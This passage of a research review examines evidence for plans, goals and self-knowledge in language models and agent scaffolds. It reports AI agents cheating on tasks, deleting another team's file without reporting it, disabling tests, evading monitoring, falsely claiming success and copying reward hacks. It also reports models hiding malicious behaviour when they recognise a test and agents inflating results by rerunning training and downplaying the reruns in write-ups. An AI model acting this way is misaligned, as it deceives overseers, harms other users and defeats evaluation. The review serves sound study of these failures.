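The J-space often contained words that appeared in neither the prompt nor the output, such as "halfway" and "done" while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was counting to five. The model could still write fluently and make many automatic inferences with the J-space suppressed, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. Many of the model's components read from the J-space and write to it, much like the shared workspace in the old speech-recognition systems. The J-space seems to have arisen in training, since nobody designed a workspace into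 the model.

In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) see several close similarities to the workspace that they think underlies conscious access in people. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences, and they mention some differences from the brain. For example, the model has no clearly separate processors that feed the workspace, and it is unclear how sharply items compete to enter it.

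The integration is also partial. Most of the model's processing happens outside the J-space, which has limited capacity and works this way in only some of the layers. *J-Space*, an article about the research, describes a model that seemed to use the fact that a language was Spanish by two routes. An intervention disrupted the route for explicit reports and flexible reasoning but left ordinary language processing intact. A robot built like this would use such a space for difficult jobs and do its routine work without it.

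The method finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, also report that noisy data from some positions distorted the averages. Their improved version reveals the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably.

Other research shows that good predictions can come from an incoherent picture of the world. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa and colleagues trained networks of the type used for language models on directions for New York taxi journeys. The networks almost always proposed legal turns, but when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by those turns, it included impossible streets. Performance could also drop sharply when detours forced a network off its expected route.

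This fits the theorem about one-step goals, since a network can name a legal next turn without a coherent map, though handling detours requires more. But these networks had trained only on routes, so the result shows that incoherence is possible, not that it occurs in every language model. A large model could have a coherent account of the conversation in its J-space and still have an incoherent map of New York.

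### Emotions and other lasting conditions

According to Nayebi's regime-tracking theorem, an agent that works under changing conditions may have to keep track of which condition applies. In 2026 Anthropic published research on "functional emotions", its term for internal patterns in its models that correspond to states such as desperation. Nayebi considers these patterns a good match for the variables in his theorem.

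Goldenberg and Gross (2026) question whether these patterns do everything that emotions do in people, such as changing how someone acts in many kinds of situations. This criticism matters even if we set aside whether the model feels anything, because a pattern that responds to desperate characters in a story could just represent the text. To track a regime, the pattern would have to last from one task to the next and change the model's choices in both.

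A language model may also need such a variable less than an animal does, because it can reread earlier text and work out its condition again at each token. Under the theorem, anything that carries the agent's history counts as memory, so a transcript that the model rereads would meet the requirement without a lasting internal mood.

I think Gurnee and colleagues report a better candidate. During some safety tests, the J-space contained words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model had recognised the situation as a test. When the researchers removed these representations, the model sometimes showed malicious behaviour that it had otherwise concealed. Whether a situation is real or a test is a hidden condition that can change the model's actions, and the intervention linked the model's representation of that condition to its choice of action. This meets half of the requirement,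 but the pattern would also have to persist across tasks.

### Incomplete explanations and newer models

Researchers can explain only part of what these models do. Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms. They chose their examples from these successes. When researchers find no plan or self-model, their tools may have missed one.

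In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey explained that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how networks work. It now focuses more on research that could improve safety within 18 months, partly because models have misbehaved in ways that need investigating and partly because their written reasoning may become a less reliable guide to what they do. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, which it described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

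Networks may be easier to explain in detail than researchers had feared. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the AI company Goodfire, argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks mix unrelated concepts arbitrarily. In one older image-recognition network, almost none of the neurons in the last layer made sense to researchers, but at least 99 percent did after ordinary improvements to the design. Cammarata's working hypothesis is that most neurons in even the largest language models are now understandable. If he is right, researchers could study a model's own neurons without first training a second network to imitate it. They would still have to work out how those neurons combine to make a plan.

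Many of these experiments also used models that are small or old by current standards. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increased with size among models of up to 14 billion parameters, so the rarity of long plans in those models is weak evidence about the largest systems. Lindsey's update reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. More of its intermediate steps must therefore happen in its internal activity, where researchers need tools like these to find them.

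## Behavioural tests of language models

Researchers can also test a model without looking inside it, by giving it a task, changing the circumstances and recording what it does. This works even on the newest commercial models, whose internal activity outsiders usually can't examine. But a large enough table listing a choice for each situation could pass any test that a planner passes, so behaviour shows what information and abilities a system has, and only rarely how it organises them. Such tests reveal most about self-knowledge and which goal prevails in a conflict, and least about levels of subgoals.

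### Questions about oneself

In 2024 Laine and colleagues published the Situational Awareness Dataset, which tests what information a language model has about itself and its circumstances. Its questions include "Which model are you?" and "What is your training cutoff date?" (Ward 2025, *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*). In another task, the model has to say how many tokens it uses to represent part of its input. The best models of the time did better than chance but much worse than the human baseline, and training them to interact with people raised their scores.

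A model can learn the answers to the first two questions from text, much as people learn from a textbook where their liver is. Developers can also state the answers in the prompt. The token question is harder to answer this way because the number depends on the model's design and few documents mention it.

Ward also points out that a system can learn a fact about itself without learning that the fact applies to it. For example, it may have learned that certain AI systems should send regular updates, but not that it is one of them, so it sends none. A test for this has to check the system's actions as well as its answers.

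Betley and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of textbook answers by giving models new habits. Ward reports that they trained models to make high-risk decisions, using examples that never described the decisions as risky, and that the models could then describe this tendency. Some models could also report, when the trigger was absent, that they had a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off). General text about AI can't explain these reports. But training on risky choices may also make a model more likely to produce words about risk on any subject, including itself. Its self-description would then be another effect of the training and might not help the model predict anything.

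In *Looking Inward* (2024), researchers trained models to predict properties of their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained other models on the same data to predict that behaviour. The models predicted their own behaviour better than the other models did, and when the researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed too. The models therefore had some information about themselves that the other models didn't get from the training examples.

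One possible explanation is that the model works out what it would answer and then describes the result. This would be the third grade of self-in-world model, but only for short answers, because a model can't predict the outcome of three hours' work this way without doing the work.

### Forecasts of success

An agent that overrates its skill may start a repair when it should fetch the engineer. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every language model they tested was overconfident, though most did better than chance at telling the tasks they would complete from the ones they would fail. Newer and larger models were generally no better at telling them apart, except among Claude models.

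A model can rank tasks correctly by how likely it is to complete them and still make bad decisions because it is overconfident. Suppose it gives itself a 90 percent chance on tasks that it completes half the time, and an 80 percent chance on tasks that it never completes. If an engineer had a 60 percent chance of completing any of the tasks, the model would attempt them all when it should leave them to the engineer. Barkan and colleagues found that the models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates, so the bad decisions came mainly from the estimates. Some models became less overconfident after failing earlier in the same session, and made much better decisions as a result.

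*Blind Spots* (2026) tested more recent models on tasks done by typing commands into a computer. The models forecast success from the task descriptions alone. On the easier set of tasks, forecasts exceeded actual success rates by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2, the least overconfident model, and by 38 points for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. On the harder set, the gaps were 15 and 41 points. The models lowered their forecasts for the harder tasks, but by less than their success rates fell.

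An agent can still overestimate its success after finishing the work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), a Gemini agent that had completed its attempts estimated a 77 percent chance of success, but its true success rate was 22 percent. If it could have handed each task to someone with a 50 percent chance of success, trusting its estimate would have led it to keep the tasks, for a regret of 1 − 0.22/0.50, or 0.56.

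Two studies found opposite trends in agents' overconfidence during a task. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) tested agents that act in a physical setting, where an action can undo a requirement that the agent has already met. The agents' forecasts began close to complete success and fell towards the actual outcome as they worked. Barkan and colleagues found that several leading models became more overconfident as they progressed. The settings may explain the difference, since unmet requirements could be easier to notice in a room than in a long piece of computer work. Lowering a forecast as things go wrong takes little self-knowledge, because anybody watching could do the same.

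Training can improve the forecasts. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes an agent rewarded for stating a confidence that matched the eventual result. It learned to recognise earlier which tasks it would fail, without becoming worse at the tasks. But in the text-based environment ALFWorld, it didn't learn to predict which of several attempts at the same task would fail. In another environment, TextWorld, it showed signs of this ability only early in an attempt.

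This resembles the robot that has stored the success rate of five-step repairs but has no separate record of its own mistakes. The success rate helps the robot choose jobs, but it needs information about how a repair is going to decide whether to abandon it halfway through.

### Guessing when the answer is missing

A model that lacks the answer to a factual question can guess or reply "I don't know". This choice also bears on self-knowledge, because giving that reply to the right questions requires some information about which answers the model lacks.

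Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. One guesses on half of the other 40 and gives 20 wrong answers, while the other guesses on a twentieth of them and gives two. If we counted only correct answers, the two models would look equally knowledgeable.

A model's accuracy and its readiness to decline questions can therefore vary separately. A high rate of guessing doesn't prove that a model lacks self-knowledge, because it could have accurate information about its uncertainty and still guess if its training rewarded correct answers and didn't penalise wrong ones. Equally, a model could get a low rate by declining almost everything, including questions it could have answered. The rate measures a policy for handling uncertainty, which depends on both self-knowledge and the penalty for a mistake.

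A better test of self-knowledge would have the model answer every question and state its confidence, then check whether its confidence was lower when it was wrong. If a model that often guesses did well on this test, developers could reduce its guessing by changing what they reward. If it did badly, they would first have to teach it to recognise which questions it is likely to get wrong.

### Effort on subgoals

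Someone who sees an agent fail at a long task can't immediately tell whether it lacked the skill or didn't apply it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities towards a given goal, and measure it as

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of skill − random result)

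A score of 0 means the agent does no better than chance, and a score of 1 means it does as well as its own skills allow.

In one of their tasks, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of the available blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and each measurement has a typical error of a tenth of the block's height, so the model should measure each block several times. Suppose there are three blocks and two models perform as follows.

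| | Random tower | Tower with full use of skill | Actual tower | Goal-directedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless model | 15.0 cm | 16.0 cm | 15.4 cm | 0.4 |
| Unskilled model | 15.0 cm | 15.4 cm | 15.4 cm | 1.0 |

Their towers are equally tall, but only the careless model could have done better with the skills it has.

To estimate how well each model would do if it fully used its skill, Everitt and colleagues first tested it on the subtask alone, which was to find the height of a single block. They recorded its errors, then simulated 10,000 rounds in which it made errors of the same size and picked the two blocks that seemed tallest. For more complex tasks, such as building two towers of equal height, they also separately tested how well the model could think of arrangements, evaluate them, choose between them and carry them out.

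Most of the eight models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements when finding the heights was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but went ahead without them. One of its readings was 11.32 centimetres, which is more than the maximum possible height of a block.

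The models usually recognised that they had to measure the blocks first, so they had the right subgoal but put too little effort into it. Everitt and colleagues mention that developers may have trained the models to keep their outputs short and finish promptly, which would conflict with careful measurement. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but not to the level its skills allowed.

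The measure assumes that a model understands how the subtasks fit together. If it doesn't, poor planning will look like lack of effort. For some tasks, the researchers had to hint that a model's first arrangement might not be the best. The measure also assumes that models try harder at short subtasks than at long tasks, which fits most of the results but may not hold for every model. Everitt and colleagues left out reasoning models because these often made up the environment's replies instead of waiting for them.

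The models ranked in roughly the same order across the four main tasks, which suggests that the score measures a fairly general trait. This consistency doesn't show that they arrange their subgoals in levels, since a flat list (measure, choose, stack) would be enough to build these towers. The models are now well out of date, so the method is of more lasting interest than the scores.

### Drifting from a goal

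An agent also has to keep pursuing its goal when it is under pressure to pursue another. In Arike, Donoway and colleagues' *Technical Report* (2025), language models managed a simulated investment fund. A model might be instructed to maximise profit, for example, while news articles and emails from investors urged it to reduce carbon emissions, and no investment served both goals. The drift score was the share of its budget that the model invested in line with its instructions without this pressure, minus the share it invested that way under pressure. If the share fell from 80 to 60 percent, the score was 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2.

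When the instructions only stated the goal of maximising profit, the four models drifted by 0.51 to 0.93. Drift nearly disappeared when the instructions added that profit was the only goal and that the model should ignore emissions completely. Some of the original drift may therefore have reflected a reasonable reading of the instructions, since a fund manager might think that a profit goal still leaves room for investors' wishes. But the emails worked best when they appealed to helpfulness or honesty, which suggests that values from training were also competing with the assigned goal.

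Another version gave the model a subgoal in the strict sense. It had to make profits until the fund reached a certain size and then switch to reducing emissions, which the larger fund would help it to do. GPT-4o mini drifted considerably after only 16 steps of pursuing profit, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, some of which had 64 such steps. Failing to sell old shares was a more common mistake than buying the wrong new ones.

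Arike and colleagues tested whether the models were losing track of instructions far back in the text. They replaced the profit-making phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token, and most of the drift went away. When they instead replaced the model's earlier answers with random strings, drift increased with the number of such answers. The models seem to have been copying the pattern of their previous behaviour, though most of the correlations that support this weren't statistically significant. This is closer to a habit than to a goal by the test psychologists use with rats.

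Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models. The newer models showed almost no drift in 30 steps under pressure, unlike GPT-4o mini, which the researchers included for comparison. They then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the assigned goal. In the longest test with a temporary subgoal, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered.

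Many of the models that failed that test had identified the right goal. They invested new money correctly but didn't sell the shares that the previous model had bought. This is some evidence of imperfect integration, because buying and selling should change together if both draw on one description of the situation and the goal. Unclear instructions can cause the same mistake. GPT-5-mini stopped making it in a related test once its instructions stated that the budget included existing shares, but the instructions in the longest test already stated this.

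By contrast, Barkan and colleagues found that models' decisions about whether to take on a task fitted the probabilities those models gave, which suggests that the estimates and the decisions drew on the same information. Neither result shows where a model stores that information, or whether it instead works it out from the text each time.

Menon and colleagues also gave models conflicting instructions, with the developer asking for profit and the user asking for lower emissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the developer in every run, while the Gemini models and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually followed the user. Qwen3-235B followed the developer more often than this second group did, although it was more easily drawn away from its goal in other tests. Following the higher-ranking instruction in an open conflict therefore seems to be a different ability from keeping to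 a goal over many steps.

A further test put an instruction in conflict with a widely shared value. The model had to order the queue in an emergency department so that insured patients came first, while critically ill patients had a 20 percent chance of dying at each step. The drift score was the share of pairs of one insured and one uninsured patient that the model put in the wrong order. With two insured and two uninsured patients, for example, there are four such pairs, so one mistake gives a score of 0.25. A model that moved the sickest patients to the front would get a high score, but it might be pursuing a goal its developers wanted it to have.

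### Cheating on tasks

In December 2026, the safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8 percent, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

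Faisal describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished the task without reporting the deletion. One explanation is that its training had rewarded finished tasks so consistently that finishing became a goal in its own right, which outweighed the other team's interests. Another is that the agent misread the task and thought it was allowed to delete the file.

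Evidence from other tests supports both explanations. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked models about their cheating in hacking tests that banned certain shortcuts. The models called what they had done wrong less than half the time and often said it was allowed, which AISI thinks may reflect genuine misunderstanding. Over 475 runs each, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated 12.6 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 cheated 9.1 percent of the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

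Misunderstanding can't explain every case. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found agents that reasoned that they shouldn't disable a test and then disabled it, so they evidently knew the rule. Such severe cases were rare. Evasion of monitoring and false reports of success each occurred in about 2 percent of sessions.

Agents may also copy cheating from what they have just read, as the investment agents copied earlier trades. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with six leading models. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94 percent cheated too. Most agents also copied a cheat labelled "rejected", so they were probably not just inferring what the rules permit. After seeing a cheat accepted, 70 percent of agents cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of those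 that had seen an empty record.

These results are evidence against a goal of cheating that operates in all circumstances. They're compatible with a goal whose influence depends on circumstances, like the maze network's attraction to cheese. To tell a goal from a copied pattern, researchers could block the shortcut an agent has seen and check whether it looks for a different one. An agent that only copies should go back to the task.

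AISI concluded that cheating depends substantially on how developers train a model, not just on its capability, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

### When a model recognises the test

A low cheating rate is less reassuring if the model behaved well because it had recognised the test. Anthropic's researchers have shown that this can happen. When they removed a model's internal representations of words such as "fake", the model sometimes showed behaviour it had concealed.

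Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deception, tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol would deliberately perform below its ability. In one of these tests, according to Forkast, the model tried to game the evaluation, but in about 70 percent of samples it was completely wrong about what the test measured. It recognised that it was being evaluated, which is a kind of self-knowledge, but had a poor model of what its evaluators wanted.

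Such a result is hard to interpret because the model's score reflects neither its normal behaviour nor a competent attempt to mislead. A low score could mean a lack of skill, a strategy, or a strategy aimed at the wrong target. Arghal and colleagues point out that consistent failure may reflect limited ability rather than the absence of a goal. Their remedy, like Everitt and colleagues', is to test the ability separately, but this fails if the model also underperforms on that test.

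### Many goals and beliefs fit the same behaviour

Even if a model never recognised that it was being tested, its behaviour in tests might not determine what it would do elsewhere. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove this in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* for agents that have a known goal, act as well as their beliefs allow, and correctly predict the effects of their actions in the environment where researchers observe them.

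In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. Forty percent of its patients have healthy blood pressure. B works for all of these patients and A works for half of them. Each treatment works for a third of the other patients. B therefore helps 60 percent of all patients and A helps 40 percent, so the AI prescribes B.

Suppose that doctors want to use the AI for patients who also take a drug that gives everyone healthy blood pressure. Nothing changes for the 40 percent whose blood pressure was already healthy. For the other 60 percent, we can't tell from the records whether better blood pressure would make either treatment work, because healthy blood pressure might only be a sign of some other advantage. So B could help anywhere from 40 to 100 percent of patients, and A from 20 to 80 percent. The AI may believe that B is still better or that A is now better, and either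 belief fits everything it has done so far.

Behaviour can still rule out some choices if the new circumstances resemble the old ones closely enough. If 90 percent of the original patients had healthy blood pressure, and among them B always worked and A never did, then B would help at least 90 percent of patients on the new drug and A at most 10 percent. Any AI that meets the assumptions would choose B. This is a reason to test agents in conditions that are common where people will use them.

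Bellot and colleagues assume that the researcher knows the goal, but usually the goal is also in question. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. They criticise an approach that attributes a goal to an agent to the extent that pursuing the goal would predict the agent's behaviour. In a maze that contains no cheese, for example, no move brings a mouse closer to cheese, so random wandering is as good a way to pursue cheese as any other. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that Everitt and colleagues' adjustment for capability may deal with cases like this.

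They think it is harder to say exactly what the goal is. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or anything that stops it being hungry. The goal is even harder to identify when other agents are involved. If two mice compete for the cheese and one moves away, that mouse may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell.

Researchers can narrow down the possibilities by replacing the cheese with bread or feeding the mouse beforehand, but there will always be some pair of goals that no test so far has separated. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score for goal-directedness only measures how well a formal model fits the system. That seems right, but behavioural tests can still be useful. A developer who wants to know whether an agent will delete other teams' files only needs tests that separate the goals that would lead it to do so from those that wouldn't,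 not a complete description of its goals.

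## Agents in use, and what their surrounding software supplies

Most behavioural tests of language models are short, but the agents that companies now use for software and research can spend days on one goal and produce far more text than a model can read at once. The goal, the plan and the lessons of earlier work have to stay available throughout. They could be stored in the model's weights, which are set during training, or in text the model writes for itself. The scaffold, the software that starts the model, gives it text to read and runs the commands it chooses, could also keep them available.

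### How long a task agents can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures agents by their time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the average time of the successful attempts as the task's length. An agent then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve to the results, which we can write as

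chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 8 hours and β is 1, the agent has a 50% chance of completing an 8-hour task and an 80% chance of completing a 2-hour task.

The horizon measures task length by how long people take, not by how long an agent can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent's success rate on individual tasks of that length can also be far from 50%. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it completed about a third on every attempt, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

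Horizons have grown quickly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced the measure, put the best models of the time at around 110 minutes. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had too few tasks hard enough for it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's measurements using much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months.

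The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. Also, multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always add the same difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, but that difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes.

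METR's older tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and agents do worse at work that requires judgment. For the latest update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. At OpenAI, agents finish 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) calculates that the tasks agents can complete with 80 percent reliability are 33 times as long when extrapolated from benchmarks as when OpenAI measures them in its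 own work.

Being able to complete long tasks doesn't show that an agent has layered subgoals. METR excludes jobs that split easily into independent pieces, such as a thousand separate maths problems. Its typical long task is debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what they have already tried. An agent needs memory for this, but a flat list of past attempts could be enough.

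### A ten-day task, step by step

Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents*, describe a scaffold they built at Salesforce and a ten-day job that an agent did with it. The agent had to reproduce a published finding that a model's training collapses if it learns from examples produced by too old a version of itself, and that a mathematical correction prevents this. A person set the goal and checked in once a day.

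The job began with a written plan for about 40 experiments in five phases. Each experiment had a card with a hypothesis, success criteria, a rule for stopping early and a limit on computing.

The second step was to keep notes. The scaffold woke the main model 211 times. Each time, the model read a short status file, decided what to do, acted and updated the file. The scaffold kept the session open until the file was updated. The model read at most forty lines of any log and had helpers summarise the rest. It lost its context (the text it can read at once) 47 times and resumed from the files each time.

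The third step was to give subgoals to helper agents, which are additional sessions of the same or other models. Each helper received a brief with its task, the goal behind it, the files to read and any constraints. For one difficult problem, the main model also wrote six ranked hypotheses and sent the helper a new directive every thirty minutes. A training step took 958 seconds after three helpers had worked on it without such guidance, and the guided helper reduced that to 180 seconds.

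Finally, a separate session with no memory of the conversation looked for flaws before the agent spent much computing time or claimed a result. Thirty such reviews produced seven critical findings. One reviewer noticed that a model could satisfy the automatic checker without solving the task, so the agent rebuilt the tasks.

| Step | In the model's weights | In the text | In the scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
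| Plan | skill at choosing experiments | phases, criteria and stopping rules | times at which the model rereads them |
| Notes | judgment about what to record | status file, journal and the person's past decisions | saving before a session ends, loading at the next |
| Helpers | skill at dividing work and reading results | briefs, progress reports and directives | starting helpers, passing failed work to a stronger model |
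| Final check | skill at finding flaws | the evidence and the criteria | a fresh session that hasn't seen the earlier conversation |

This system has hierarchical abstraction. Nijkamp and colleagues count seven levels, from a command that takes seconds to a goal that takes a week, and at each level a short file summarises the level below. The person is responsible for the top two levels. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar division of labour, in which agents carry out well-defined research tasks lasting up to a few days, while people set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

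The system settles many conflicts between subgoals by fixed rules. If an experiment meets its stopping rule, the main model ends it, even if a helper has reasons to continue. Certain decisions always go to the person. The status file is a shared description of the situation, but it is limited because the main model can't connect two facts if a summary has left one out. The scaffold therefore passes warnings and stop decisions up the levels in full.

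Nayebi's result about forgetting implies that an agent that keeps losing its context needs some memory outside that context. That memory doesn't necessarily need seven levels, since the agent might instead search one long journal. Nijkamp and colleagues call the campaign an existence proof, and they didn't repeat it with fewer levels.

### A tree of subgoals

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SELFGOAL*, did compare a scaffold that has levels with several alternatives. SelfGoal starts with a broad goal, such as making the most profit in an auction, and repeats three steps:

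1. The model chooses the most useful subgoals for the current situation from the lowest level of a tree.
2. The scaffold adds these to the prompt, and the model acts.
3. The model breaks the chosen subgoals into more specific ones, based on what has just happened. The scaffold adds them to the tree unless they are too similar to existing ones.

The scaffold maintains the tree, but the model writes it and decides which subgoals matter now. Many entries, such as "watch for bargains", are advice rather than states to bring about. The model acts on a flat list because it receives only the lowest-level entries. The higher levels matter mainly because the lower ones came from them.

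In the auction, four agents with $20,000 each bid on 15 items. Yang and colleagues rated the agents by their profits, using a scale designed for ranking players of online games. They compared SelfGoal with ReAct, a simple scaffold in which the model reasons in writing before it acts, and with CLIN, which keeps a list of lessons from experience. GPT-3.5 scored 27.4 with SelfGoal, 22.9 with ReAct and 21.2 with CLIN. GPT-4, the stronger model, scored 39.0 with both SelfGoal and CLIN and 36.5 with ReAct, so SelfGoal's tree gave it no advantage over CLIN's list.

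Yang and colleagues report that SelfGoal used about five times the baseline's computation and scored 5.9 points higher than ReAct in that comparison. Extra computation alone probably doesn't explain the gain, because a smaller version of the tree used less computation than ADAPT, another method that breaks goals down, and still did better. More detail didn't always help, since the most detailed trees contained repetitive advice that crowded out other useful entries.

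They also tested SelfGoal in ScienceWorld, a simulated environment where an agent has to carry out multi-step tasks. The table shows average scores by task length.

| Model and scaffold | All tasks | Long | Medium | Short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 13.7 | 2.9 | 15.7 | 28.5 |
| GPT-3.5 with SelfGoal | 17.3 | 6.4 | 21.9 | 29.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 20.7 | 10.7 | 26.7 | 29.6 |
| GPT-4o mini with SelfGoal | 24.3 | 15.1 | 31.5 | 31.0 |

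The tree helped little with short tasks and considerably more with longer ones, as we would expect if levels save computation. GPT-4o mini without the tree did better overall than the older GPT-3.5 with it, so a better model can more than make up for a missing scaffold. But GPT-4o mini still gained about as much from the tree as GPT-3.5 did. All these models are old now, and current ones might gain much less.

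### Lost constraints and inflated reports

When a long job fills the context, scaffolds often have the model replace earlier text with a summary. Chen's *Governance decay* (2026), which Nijkamp and colleagues cite, is about how these summaries can silently erase safety constraints. If a user tells an agent on the first day not to touch the customer database, and a summary on the third day omits this, the agent will then act as if the user had never given the instruction.

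Even a small risk of dropping the constraint adds up over many summaries. If each summary had a 1 percent chance of dropping it, the constraint would survive 47 summaries only 62 percent of the time, or 9 percent of the time if the chance were 5 percent. Engineers can avoid the problem by keeping the constraint in a separate file that the model rereads in full.

In *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) recommend this kind of repetition as a remedy for goal drift. They also want the system to keep an explicit record of its goals and subgoals, detect when the agent is straying, and revise the goal itself, through a slower process, when it no longer fits. They argue by analogy with cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century science of control to which Ashby contributed, and don't measure how much each remedy helps.

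Writing a rule down doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. In the Salesforce campaign, a helper that was supposed to watch a running job ended its session too early and left computers idle. The main model added a rule against this to every brief, but it happened again. The failure stopped only after the scaffold began enforcing the rule by keeping such helpers from ending their sessions. One incident is weak evidence, but here the model dropped a subgoal that its brief stated correctly.

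Agents also give misleading accounts of their results. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of graphics processor time each to invent a training technique as good as a recent human one that neither had seen. Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement, after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 wrote that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them.

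Owen and Bye can't tell how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion. But the transcripts show that both models had recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores, so they didn't lack information about what they had done. A better self-model therefore wouldn't necessarily have fixed the problem, but it might help to have a reviewer read the experiment logs as well as the write-up.

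A scaffold can also make up for poor self-knowledge. The Salesforce system has a reviewer check a helper's work instead of asking the helper how likely it is to succeed. If the reviewer rejects the work, the helper tries again, and after a second rejection a stronger model takes over. Suppose a helper succeeds on 60 percent of its attempts, and the reviewer accepts all good work and catches 80 percent of failures. The system then gets 79 percent of jobs right without the stronger model, passes 10 percent to that model, and accepts bad work on the other 11 percent. A more accurate reviewer would reduce that last figure, even if the helper's self-knowledge didn't improve.

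Wang and colleagues argue that a sufficiently autonomous agent must monitor its own reasoning, for example to notice that it is repeating itself. A few lines of code that count identical commands could detect the simplest loops. So the whole system can have some of what the third grade of self-in-world model provides, even if the AI model inside it has none.

### In the model or in the whole system

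The models in these systems write most of the plans, briefs and subgoal trees themselves. So even if long tasks need levels of subgoals, developers' use of scaffolds doesn't show that models can't produce them. When Yang and colleagues had GPT-4 write the subgoal tree and GPT-3.5 use it, the auction score was 2.9 points higher than with a tree written by GPT-3.5. The quality of these subgoals therefore depends on abilities in the model's weights. The models mainly lack a way to keep this text beyond one context, which the scaffold supplies.

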